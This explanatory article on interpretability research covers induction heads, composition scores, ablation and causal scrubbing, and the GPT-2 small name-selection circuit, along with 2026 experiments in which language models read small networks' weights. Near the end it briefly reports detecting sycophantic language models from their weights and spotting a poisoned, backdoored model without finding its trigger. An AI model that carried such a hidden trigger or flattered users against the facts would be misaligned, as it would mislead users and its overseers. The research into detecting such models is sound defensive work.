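The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For Q-composition, the formula uses W^h_QK with its rows and columns swapped, and for V-composition it uses W^h_OV. If head p writes only in directions that head h does not read from, the product and the score are both zero.

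Two random matrices also overlap a little, so the team subtracted the average score of random matrices with the same shapes. In a residual stream of 768 numbers, that average is about 1/√768, or 0.036. Small differences can matter, because even two heads that use exactly the same 64 directions, all equally, would score only 0.125.

In the results as first published, one first-layer head had K-composition with several second-layer heads, and nothing else stood out. That first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and somewhat to the current token and the one two back. The second-layer heads it composed with were the induction heads. Most other heads seemed to work alone, like the heads of a one-layer model.

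The figure behind this account was wrong. The team had written a software library to speed up calculations with large matrices, and it used a shortcut that changes the order of multiplication. The shortcut is valid for eigenvalues, because AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, but not for norms. A small example shows the difference:

A = [0 1; 0 0], B = [1 0; 0 0]

Here AB contains only zeros, so its norm is 0. BA equals A, whose norm is 1. All the eigenvalues of AB and BA are 0.

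According to the correction, the faulty calculation measured how much a later head's queries draw on the directions the earlier head writes to. Induction heads should have this property, so the figure highlighted them and filtered out other kinds of composition. In the corrected figure, the connection to the previous-token head is as important as before, but the figure shows more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

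The correction leaves the main finding intact but weakens the claim that little else was going on. The bug affected only this figure. Anyone who cites the original figure as evidence that a trained model contains a single clean two-head circuit is relying on a version its authors have withdrawn.

### Matching, copying and the charge of circularity

A high composition score shows that two heads are connected, but not what the connection does. If the induction account is right, the table M should also match tokens with themselves, and the head's output table should copy. Elhage and colleagues tested both with the eigenvalue ratio they had used to find copying heads. When they plotted each head by its two ratios, all the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both are high.

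The researchers raised an objection to their own test. They had picked these heads for their large K-composition, and M is the K-composition term, so the result might only reflect how they had selected the heads. They replied that there is no particular reason for a large term to have positive eigenvalues, and that their selection did not favour copying in the output table.

The reply is correct. Reversing the sign of every entry in a head's query matrix leaves the composition score unchanged but reverses the sign of every eigenvalue of M, so a head with a ratio of 1 would then have a ratio of −1. Selecting heads by their score therefore can't produce positive eigenvalues by itself.

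The bug makes the objection slightly stronger, because the faulty score was closer to a test for induction than the team realised. But the reply still holds, because reversing the signs doesn't change the faulty score either.

As in one-layer models, a high ratio shows matching or copying only on average. The evidence also comes from a single model. The hypothesis came partly from seeing where these heads attended in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, so a fair test needed texts that had not been used to form it.

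### Repeated random tokens and the induction score

Elhage and colleagues drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the resulting sequence three times. Such text is unlike anything in training, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help predict it. The induction heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token.

This result would be hard to explain if the heads had only learned common phrases. Olsson and colleagues point out that testing on random text also rules out a simpler kind of head, one that attends to any earlier word that could plausibly come next. On natural text, such a head would often attend to the same places as an induction head.

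The test leads to a number that anyone can calculate for any head in any model. Show the model a random sequence of n tokens twice. At each position i in the second copy, the token that followed the earlier occurrence is at position i − n + 1. The induction score is the average attention to that position:

induction score = (1/n) Σ a_{i, i−n+1}, for i from n + 1 to 2n

A head that always attended to the right token would score 1. On a sequence of 50 different tokens shown twice, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. On the same sequence, the hand-set head, extended to a larger vocabulary and given a match strength of 5, would score about 0.67, even though it implements the induction mechanism exactly. The score depends on both the head and the sequence length, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

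In trained models the scores form a continuum, so any cut-off for calling a head an induction head is partly a matter of choice, though Olsson and colleagues found a clear group of heads far above chance. The score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require the head's output to raise the logit of the token it attends to.

Neither condition covers how the head finds the right token. The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns that people often conflate two definitions, the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues derived from the weights of a small model and the behaviour on random text. A head with the two-head mechanism will show the behaviour, but showing the behaviour doesn't prove that a head has the mechanism.

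In models that store position information in the residual stream, an earlier head could instead find the previous A and copy its position, and a later head could attend to the position after it. This would be Q-composition and would give the same induction score. A high score is therefore evidence of what a head does on repeated text, but identifying its mechanism requires evidence from the weights or from experiments on the running model.

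According to the post, a head's behaviour on random text may also be a fallback. Random text has almost no patterns except repetition, so a head that does something more complicated on ordinary text might only perform induction there.

### How trained models depart from the two-head picture

Elhage and colleagues presented the two-head circuit as the minimal way to build an induction head, and trained heads are often more complicated. Some other two-layer models have a first-layer head that attends further back than one token. If a second-layer head combines that head's output with information about the token before the current one, it can require two tokens in a row to match. It would then distinguish an earlier "X A B" from an earlier "Y A C" when "X A" appears again later in the text. *Some common confusion about induction heads* notes that causal scrubbing, which tests a proposed circuit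 by replacing activations, showed that heads use many more paths than the minimal circuit contains, even in small attention-only models.

The most detailed study of these complications is *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024). They trained a two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads in each layer, on a small classification task. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a repeat of one of the images, for which the model had to give the matching label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could not memorise them and had to look back at the earlier pair. It reached 99.99% accuracy and did almost as well on characters it had never seen.

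All eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour, and head 3 was the strongest. When Singh and colleagues kept only head 3, accuracy was about 98%, and it was about the same when they kept only the other seven. The heads' contributions add up, and the weaker ones together can replace the strongest. Accuracy hardly changed when any one of the weaker heads was switched off, so that test alone could wrongly suggest that those heads did nothing.

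The model didn't need this redundancy to solve the task. Singh and colleagues retrained it eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only active one. All eight versions learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the full model. Spare heads may therefore be useful mainly for speeding up learning.

The connections between the layers were just as untidy. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. To see which connections could work alone, the team left one head active in each layer and kept the second layer's value vectors as they were in the full model. Several pairs did clearly better than guessing:

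| Previous-token head | Second-layer heads it can serve |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 1, 3 |

The best pair, heads 2 and 3, reached 90%. A diagram with one previous-token head and one induction head would describe that pair quite well but leave out several other routes to the same answer.

The first layer also did a job that the minimal circuit leaves out. Singh and colleagues removed groups of first-layer heads while holding either the second layer's attention patterns or its value vectors at their normal settings:

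| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with patterns held | Accuracy with values held |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads affect almost only where the later heads attend, as the induction account predicts. The other five heads affect what the later heads copy, which is V-composition. Without these five heads, accuracy falls below 50%, the level a model could reach by guessing between the two labels in the sequence. The minimal circuit doesn't need V-composition because its later head copies B directly from B's embedding. Elhage and colleagues found that V-composition mattered little in their language model, so its importance may depend on the task or the size of the model.

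Singh and colleagues also calculated composition scores for this model. The scores showed the strongest connections, such as the one between heads 2 and 3, but were much noisier than the results of switching heads on and off. Such noise makes it harder to trace circuits from weights alone, although it may be especially bad in this model, where eight heads per layer share a residual stream of only 64 numbers.

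Other results from the same study support dividing the mechanism into matching and copying. The team fixed some parts of the circuit at their ideal behaviour throughout training and watched how fast the rest developed. Increasing the number of character classes slowed the learning of the matching part but not the copying part, while increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. The two parts would probably not respond so differently if the division were only a convenient way of describing the weights.

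In versions of the task with only two possible labels, Singh and colleagues sometimes found that the model copied both labels from the sequence, and that one head attended to the wrong label and subtracted it. This head helped produce the right answer, but a search for heads that attend to the correct label would have missed it.

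## Checking whether the heads can be found from the weights alone

If a model's weights are readable, someone should be able to tell from them which heads do what without running the model. Elhage and colleagues did not test this cleanly, because they had already seen where their induction heads attended. In November 2026, researchers ran stricter tests in which a large language model read the weights of small models. The researchers also ran the small models and measured what the heads did, so they could check the answers.

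In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked it what the networks did, how to repair them and what weights a new network should have. One of their eight experiments asked Astra to find particular attention heads in three transformers that predict text one character at a time. Each transformer had about 7.2 million weights, and their training texts were Python code, English and romaji (Japanese in Latin letters). Astra received only the four middle blocks of each model, without the embeddings or the output matrix. In all three models, it listed exactly the heads that measurements identified as induction heads.

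### The replication

The original post gives no grading rules or controls for this experiment. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, and fixed the grading rules before the first run. Kundu trained three new models on the same kinds of text, each with four blocks of six heads. Removing the embeddings and output layers left 7.1 million weights. Claude could analyse these weights with Python code, but could not run the network or any part of it, even on a random vector. In the prompt, Kundu described induction heads and previous-token heads and asked for a list of each, without suggesting a method. Claude made five attempts per model.

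Calculating the token-to-token tables that Elhage and colleagues used requires the embeddings. Products of two heads' weights are still meaningful without them. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the norm or eigenvalues of such a product, so composition scores don't depend on the axes. Testing whether a head matches characters with themselves is harder, because the matching table M has the embedding matrix on both sides. Its nonzero eigenvalues are those of W^h_QK W^p_OV W_E W_Eᵀ, so they depend on which directions of the stream the characters occupy. The romaji model's 81 characters can occupy at most 81 of the stream's 384 directions, and the reader has to work out which ones.

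Claude used much the same method in all 15 runs to check whether the heads could be found from the weights alone. It computed each head's QK and OV products, estimated which directions carried characters and which carried positions, and compared composition scores with those of random matrices. Claude used the term "K-composition" in every run.

Kundu scored the answers with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of listed heads that are correct, and recall is the share of correct heads that appear in the list:

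F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect list scores 1. Kundu determined the correct answers by running the full models and counting a head as an induction head if its induction score was at least 0.3. Each model had exactly one. In the table, 3.1 means head 1 of layer 3, which is the fourth and last layer because the numbering starts at zero.

| Training text | Measured induction head | Claude's most frequent list | F1 of that list |
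|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.1 (score 0.52) | 3.0, 3.1, 3.4, 3.5 | 0.40 |
| Romaji | 3.2 (score 0.36) | 3.2 | 1.00 |
| English | 3.3 (score 0.57) | 3.0, 3.2, 3.3 | 0.50 |

The list included the measured head in 15 of 15 runs, and the mean F1 was 0.70. The 15 of 15 is weaker evidence than it looks, because five runs on the same model are not independent, which leaves only three independent tests. Someone who knew only that induction heads tend to be in late layers could pick last-layer heads at random, as many for each model as in the table's lists. Those picks would include the measured head in all three models about once in 18 tries (4/6 × 1/6 × 3/6).

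Kundu's ranking result is much stronger. In every run, each head that Claude named had a higher measured induction score than each head it left out. The same random picks would do this in all three models only about once in 1,800 tries. The extra heads that lowered F1 were the next most induction-like in their models, with scores between 0.03 and 0.19.

The mean F1 for previous-token heads was 0.78. Claude was right about the romaji and English models in 9 of 10 runs. The Python model had two such heads, and Claude never found the stronger one, head 2.0, which had a score of 0.66. It had concluded that previous-token heads must be in the first layer. That is true of the minimal two-layer circuit, but a four-layer model can have one in a later layer.

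Claude also missed the other previous-token head in two of the five Python runs. A head that looks back a fixed distance acts on position vectors somewhat like a rotation, with an angle that depends on the distance. Without the position embeddings, Claude could use the angles only to compare distances, so it had to guess which head looked back exactly one character.

Claude's answers would be useless if it named induction heads in every model just because the prompt described them. In other experiments of the replication, Kundu included 10 untrained networks, with random starting weights, and the prompt allowed "untrained" as an answer. Claude recognised all 10, often from the typical size of starting weights. But these networks were built for games, control tasks and drawing shapes. The attention-head test had no such control, though its prompt did allow an empty list. A trained transformer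 without induction heads would be a better control than an untrained one, because Claude couldn't recognise it as easily from its weights.

### Heads with a known description, and other properties

Claude did far worse when asked for the training language. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, with a stated confidence of 0.3 to 0.4, and never considered romanised Japanese. Its five correct answers are therefore no evidence that it read the language from the weights. It estimated that characters took up 75 to 100 directions in the Python model and 26 to 38 in the other two, a useful clue that it explained away.

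Astra named the right language in all six attempts, two per model, so the weights probably hold some trace of it. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra's stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62.

An induction head is easier to find because people have written down what to look for, and because that description concerns only how weights relate to each other. A head that matches a character with its earlier copy is an induction head whether the character is a bracket or a vowel. But to recognise Python in the weights, a reader has to connect them to something outside the model.

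In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found a similar split in an image classifier. From the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Claude correctly separated the vehicle outputs from the animal outputs. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude still found the two groups in their new positions, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted because it had relied on the usual order of the labels. This was a single run on one network, without tools, but it shows that a reader can correctly identify structure in the weights while relying on memory to interpret it.

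Tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, have given conflicting results. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra pairs of versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model, with one sycophantic version in each pair. From the weights alone, Astra failed in all four attempts. When it could also see attention patterns, it chose correctly for all three pairs, though Maier notes that this would happen by chance one time in eight. In Kundu's replication, Claude was right in all six attempts from the weights alone.

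The conditions were different, however. Kundu supplied the embedding matrix and vocabulary, and it is unclear whether Astra had them. Kundu's sycophantic models had also learned to repeat whichever answer the user suggested, often a label such as "B" or "3". Claude calculated output tables and looked for late heads that copy answer labels, so it could search for copying, which, unlike sycophancy, has a known description. The honest models were no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions, so the test compared models that copy the user with models that don't, and it provided little evidence about subtler sycophancy. There were also only three pairs, and Claude named the same head in both attempts on each pair, so the evidence is closer to three correct choices than to six.

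It is also unclear whether Claude found the right heads. Kundu checked whether the heads it named attended much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. The heads named from weights alone failed this check in all six runs, while those named with the help of attention patterns passed in all six. The failures aren't conclusive, because Claude's claims were about what the heads copy, and the check measured where they attend. Kundu did not test the heads by switching them off.

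Recognising that a model is unusual can also be much easier than explaining what is unusual about it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute asked Astra to pick out a small language model that someone had poisoned during training. Astra read the weights as plain text, without running code, and picked out the poisoned model in all 10 runs. It never found the input that triggers the bad behaviour or described that behaviour.

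### What the critics' objections establish

The attention-head result doesn't support Takehi and colleagues' claim that the abilities they found are well past what they would expect from humans or conventional algorithms. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra used Python to find the heads, and that only three of the experiments involved reading raw numbers without tools. The largest network in those three had about 172,000 weights. Astra also found the heads with the method that Elhage and colleagues had published five years earlier. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they never mentioned the method to Astra.

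Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a good human researcher could have done all the tasks. One task was to name the game a small network had learned to play. Goedecke wrote a three-line script that turns the first layer of such a network into a heatmap of the board. In Breakout, for example, the player's weights form a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves.

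These are good objections to a claim about what language models can do, but they support the claim that weights are readable. The method located the right heads in models it had never been applied to, which is stronger evidence than success only for its inventors on the model they developed it on. Kundu's models also include the MLP layers that Elhage and colleagues left out of theirs. These results strengthen the existence claim and modestly support the recurrence claim. But the readers knew in advance what an induction head is, so neither experiment shows that a reader can discover an unfamiliar mechanism from weights alone.

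The results that drew the most attention were about writing weights, and they are less relevant to whether weights can be understood. Astra wrote the weights of a network that scored 517 points at Breakout, compared with 25 for a network of the same design that Takehi and colleagues had trained in the usual way. Maier objects that Astra designed a program and translated it into weights, and that this does not show that Astra understands weights produced by training.

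The written networks support this. Goworek and colleagues found that only 815 of the Breakout network's 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two language models independently translated the network back into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports that 99% of the weights were exactly zero in a set of written transformers for language tasks. Training leaves few weights at zero and spreads the computation across many weights.

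Where no simple program exists, written weights do much worse. In tests by Goworek and colleagues, Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right about 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82% accuracy, and training gave 97%. Like the induction circuit with weights set by hand, a written network shows that weights can hold a readable algorithm, but not that training produces one.

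*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) reports larger-scale tests of reading, repairing and building small networks. Astra passed all 448 test cases in which the weights alone determine the answer. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved weights learned in training.

Of those failures, 228 also depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra never saw, so they do not show that trained weights are unreadable. In five groups of tasks where Astra failed, programs of 2 to 30 lines passed most of the cases. Failure can therefore come from a poor choice of method, even when the weights contain what is needed.

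### What a simple script could do

If composition scores provide most of the information needed to find induction heads, a short script might find them as well as Claude does. It would list the later head of every pair with a high K-composition score. Each of Kundu's models has 216 pairs of heads in different layers. Neither Takehi and colleagues nor Kundu compared the language model with such a script, so we don't know how much the model's extra analysis added.

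The best evidence on how well scores alone work comes from *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* by Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026). They first looked at the links from the two clearest previous-token heads to the clearest induction head in a two-layer attention-only model. The composition score was high for only one of the two links, and many other pairs of heads also had fairly high scores. A script would probably find the main induction head in such a model, along with a number of false positives.

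They proposed a different measure, the projection kernel, which ignores how strongly a head uses each direction and counts only how far two sets of directions overlap. In GPT-2 small, a head can write to 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and a later head's keys can read from 64. One finds the closest pair of directions, one from each set, then the closest pair at right angles to those already chosen, and so on. If θ_i is the angle between the directions in pair i, the projection kernel is

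PK = cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + … + cos² θ_64

If the heads share exactly 20 directions and the rest are perpendicular, PK is 20. For two random sets of directions, PK averages 64²/768, or about 5.3.

The composition score depends on the strength of each direction, while PK ignores it. Suppose a head writes to two directions with strengths of 10 and 1. One later head reads equally from the strong direction and an unrelated one, and another reads equally from the weak direction and the same unrelated one. Each later head shares one direction with the first, so PK is 1 for both. The composition score is 10/(√101 × √2), or 0.70, for the head that reads the strong direction and 0.07 for the head that reads the weak one. Ignoring strength is not obviously an improvement, since a strong direction may well matter more, so the two measures have to be judged by their results.

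For GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues used labels from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, who had run the model on sentences about two people and identified the heads that help it choose the right name. With some additions, 36 of the model's 144 heads had a label. The team ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and measured how well the top of the ranking picked out labelled heads, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one, because a quarter of the heads have labels.

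| Measure | Earlier output to later queries | Earlier output to later keys | Earlier output to later values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |

On average, the composition score was barely better than chance. It did best on keys, the connection an induction head needs. The projection kernel was clearly better, but still far from reliable. It also outperformed the composition score on average in two other small models, with 0.268 compared with 0.141 in BLOOM-560M and 0.251 compared with 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

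Some of the apparent errors may be correct, because the labels come mostly from one task and an unlabelled head may matter in another. Others are clearly omissions. Wang and colleagues found by running the model that induction heads pass information to heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but the overlap for that link is too small to place it among the strongest connections. Many newer models also share key and value weights between heads, which produces ties and makes individual heads harder to tell apart.

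A high overlap also does not show what a head does. In GPT-2 small, head 7 of layer 4 stood out because it overlaps strongly with many heads before and after it. Yamagiwa and colleagues suspected from this pattern that the head attends to its own position and passes information along, but they had to run the model and look at where the head attended to confirm it.

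## Testing a circuit by intervening on the running model

Weights can suggest which heads work together, but researchers usually have to run the model to confirm what those heads do. They change something inside the model while it processes a text and see whether the output changes. Unlike an attention pattern alone, this gives causal evidence, but only for the texts tested and the change made.

### Ablation and patching

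The experimenter first chooses a set of texts and a measure of success. For a circuit for selecting between two names, the measure might be the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. The experimenter then ablates part of the model, which means removing its contribution, and sees how far the measure falls. To test a whole circuit, the experimenter ablates everything outside it.

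Later layers always receive input from every head, so removing a head's contribution means replacing it with something else. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts. Resample ablation, also called activation patching, uses the head's output on one other text, often a copy with a key word changed.

The choice matters because the three methods remove different information. Suppose a head writes 12 when the next word should be "Mary" and 8 when it should be "John". The average of 10 tells later layers that a name comes next, and the difference tells them which name. On a "Mary" text the methods do the following:

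| Method | Replacement | "A name comes next" | Which name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | lost | lost |
| Mean | 10 | kept | lost |
| Resample from a "John" text | 8 | kept | points to John |

A head can look essential under zero ablation even if it carries only information that all the test texts share. Mean ablation avoids this problem, but the average it substitutes may be a value the head never produces on real text. Resampling substitutes a value the head does produce, though on a different text.

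Experimenters also choose how many later parts of the model receive the replacement. Every later layer can read a head's output, so replacing that output affects all of them. An edge is a connection between two parts, and edge ablation replaces only what one particular later part reads from the head. This is a better test of a circuit that specifies connections as well as heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

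In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let F(M) be the full model's average score on the task, and F(C) its average score when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. C∖K is the circuit with a further set of parts K ablated, and M∖K is the full model with only K ablated.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to score about the same as the model, so this gap should be small:

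|F(M) − F(C)|

Completeness requires them to stay similar when the same parts are ablated in both. For every set K taken from the circuit, this gap should be small:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

Minimality requires every part v of the circuit to matter in at least one situation. For each v, there should be some set K of other circuit parts that makes this gap large:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

Faithfulness alone isn't enough. Suppose a model has two identical groups of heads, and either group can do the task alone with a score of 4. A circuit containing only the first group is perfectly faithful. But if K is that whole group, removing K from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty with a score of 0, while the model still scores 4 using the second group. The completeness gap of 4 shows that the circuit is missing heads. A circuit with both groups is complete and also minimal in this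 sense, because each head becomes necessary once the other group is removed.

Completeness is much harder to check than faithfulness. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so researchers can only search for one that shows the circuit is incomplete.

### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

These criteria test which parts belong to a circuit but reveal little about what each part does. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, tests more detailed claims. Any account of a mechanism implies that some activations don't matter, or matter only in certain respects. Causal scrubbing replaces those activations with their values on other texts and checks whether the model still behaves the same.

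The forum post *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Two second-layer heads looked like induction heads, and one first-layer head mostly attended to the previous token. The team tested predictions only after tokens where induction tends to help, and measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability.

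The model's normal loss on these predictions was 0.160. When the two induction heads received a different text from the rest of the model, the loss rose to 0.213. An account that preserves everything important about the heads should bring it back to 0.160, so the team scored each account by the share of the increase it recovered:

recovered = (0.213 − loss under the account) / (0.213 − 0.160)

The simple two-head account consists of three claims. The induction head's values come only from the embedding of the token it attends to. Its queries come only from the embedding of the current token. Its keys come only from what the previous-token head copies from one position back. These claims recovered 90%, 51% and 79% of the loss, respectively, when tested one at a time, and 35% when tested together.

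The claim about queries was the least accurate, because first-layer heads also change the current token's residual stream before the induction head reads it. The team then refined the account step by step:

| Account | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Simple two-head account | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, through what they typically copy from the current token and, for keys, the previous one | 62% |
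| Queries and keys draw on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Three first-layer heads act, for queries, as if they always attended to the current token | 86% |
| The previous-token head also behaves differently around some tokens, such as quotation marks and "a" | 89% |

In the third row, the heads can match several consecutive tokens instead of just one. The fourth row covers heads that attend to every copy of the current token. In the first layer, all copies have the same embedding, so such a head produces the same output as if it had attended only to the current token. The team also left these three heads and the previous-token head entirely unscrubbed. That recovered 91%, but it provides less information about what the heads do.

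The 35% shows that the textbook description leaves out much of what these heads use, but it is not the share of the mechanism that the description gets right. The measure can fall below zero or rise above 100%, so it isn't a true fraction. The result didn't surprise specialists, and some of the researchers who did the original work on induction heads guessed roughly the right numbers in advance.

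The 89% also needs qualification. The team used the test itself to guide the refinements, and the share recovered is lower when measured on all tokens. A vaguer account tends to recover more because it allows fewer replacements, and an account that made no claims would recover 100%. The refined account is still fairly specific and keeps the central idea of matching the current token against the predecessors of earlier tokens, but it is much longer than the two-head account.

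### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model trained on ordinary text is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for identifying indirect objects. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". On sentences built from 15 templates, the model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

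A person could solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 heads do something close to this. They traced the circuit backwards from the logits, first finding the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on. To do this they used path patching, which replaces what one head sends directly to a chosen later part of the model while keeping the other heads fixed. They took the replacements from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to".

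In the "Mary and John" sentence, the classes work as follows:

| Class | Heads | Active at | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and give a similar signal |
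| S-inhibition heads | 4 | final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from John |
| Name movers | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final "to" | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | final "to" | Mostly copy names when the regular name movers are ablated |

(The S stands for the subject, here John.) The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

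The evidence is strongest for the name movers. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. The team also passed names directly through each name mover's OV circuit, and the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

For the S-inhibition heads, the team tested what kind of information they send. These heads might pass on which name to avoid, or where in the sentence that name first appeared. By patching in activations from altered sentences, the team could reverse either signal separately. The results fit a simple formula:

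logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

In the formula, p is 1 if the position signal is normal and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is normal, random or reversed. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal matters more than the name signal. The formula was fitted to only six results, but it is much more specific than the finding that these heads are important.

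At the second "John", an induction head would normally raise the probability of "went", the word that followed "John" before. In this circuit, later heads use its output mainly as a signal of where the first "John" was. Two of the circuit's four induction heads clearly showed induction on repeated random tokens, while the other two had less distinct attention patterns. For lack of time, Wang and colleagues did not check the weights of these heads the way Elhage and colleagues had, so the evidence for this part of the circuit comes mostly from experiments with activations.

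The circuit also depends on parts that the explanation doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer in place. Ablating the first one reversed the model's preference. Ablating any one of the others had little effect, but ablating all of them together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. The explanation covers how the 26 heads move information between words, but nobody had worked out what the MLP layers do, even though they are essential.

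### The completeness test and the backup heads

With all other heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the model's 3.56. It therefore kept 87% of the model's performance.

A cruder circuit of only 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers, did even better by this measure, with a gap of 0.1. Leaving out heads that lower the right answer's logit can offset leaving out heads that raise it. Anyone judging by faithfulness alone would choose the smaller circuit and miss both groups of heads.

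The larger circuit did better than the cruder one on the easier completeness tests. When Wang and colleagues ablated random sets of its heads, and then whole classes, the circuit and the model still performed similarly. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gap between the two, adding one head at a time, they found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes; one contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The larger circuit therefore fails the completeness test about as badly as the cruder one, and its failures don't point to any obvious missing piece.

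All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some barely did. For two of the backup heads, the largest reported effect was a change from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the model's logit difference. This shows that the two heads have some effect, but not that a useful explanation must include them.

The team discovered the backup heads by accident when they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the right name, and one negative name mover had begun to help. Someone who ran only this experiment might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

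Wang and colleagues kept the eight strongest replacements that weren't already in the circuit. Four behave much like regular name movers. The others are more varied, and one mostly copies the wrong name. They suspected the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that this kind of compensation is common across ordinary text, even after ablation of a single head, though it is noisy and incomplete. Perhaps 30% of it comes from layer normalisation and requires no backup mechanism. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, so removing a large contribution increases the effect of everything that remains.

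Kadem and Zheng point out that compensation makes it hard to judge a head's importance from an ablation. Ablating a head may have a small effect because the head does nothing, or because another head can replace it.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse it. They inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift. The model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the confusion. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, but the prediction could have failed.

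### How far the score depends on the method

The 87% comes from one way of running the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. It then retested the indirect-object circuit with several variations. Some gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

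Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using resampled activations instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating heads at every word instead of only at the words where they have no role in the circuit. The number of sentences used to calculate the averages also affected the score. The version of the test closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit ablated edges at specific word positions, and its median score was well over 100%. This is more worrying than the other variation because testing the hypothesis as stated requires that version.

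The score also depends on how one takes the average. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.0 for the circuit and 2.05 for the model, so the circuit scores 98%. But on the individual sentences it scores 75% and 1,000%, which average to more than 500%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which is the more stable choice. It also hides how badly the circuit does on some sentences. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread between individual prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. (Scores that extreme are probably due to sentences where the model itself barely prefers either name.)

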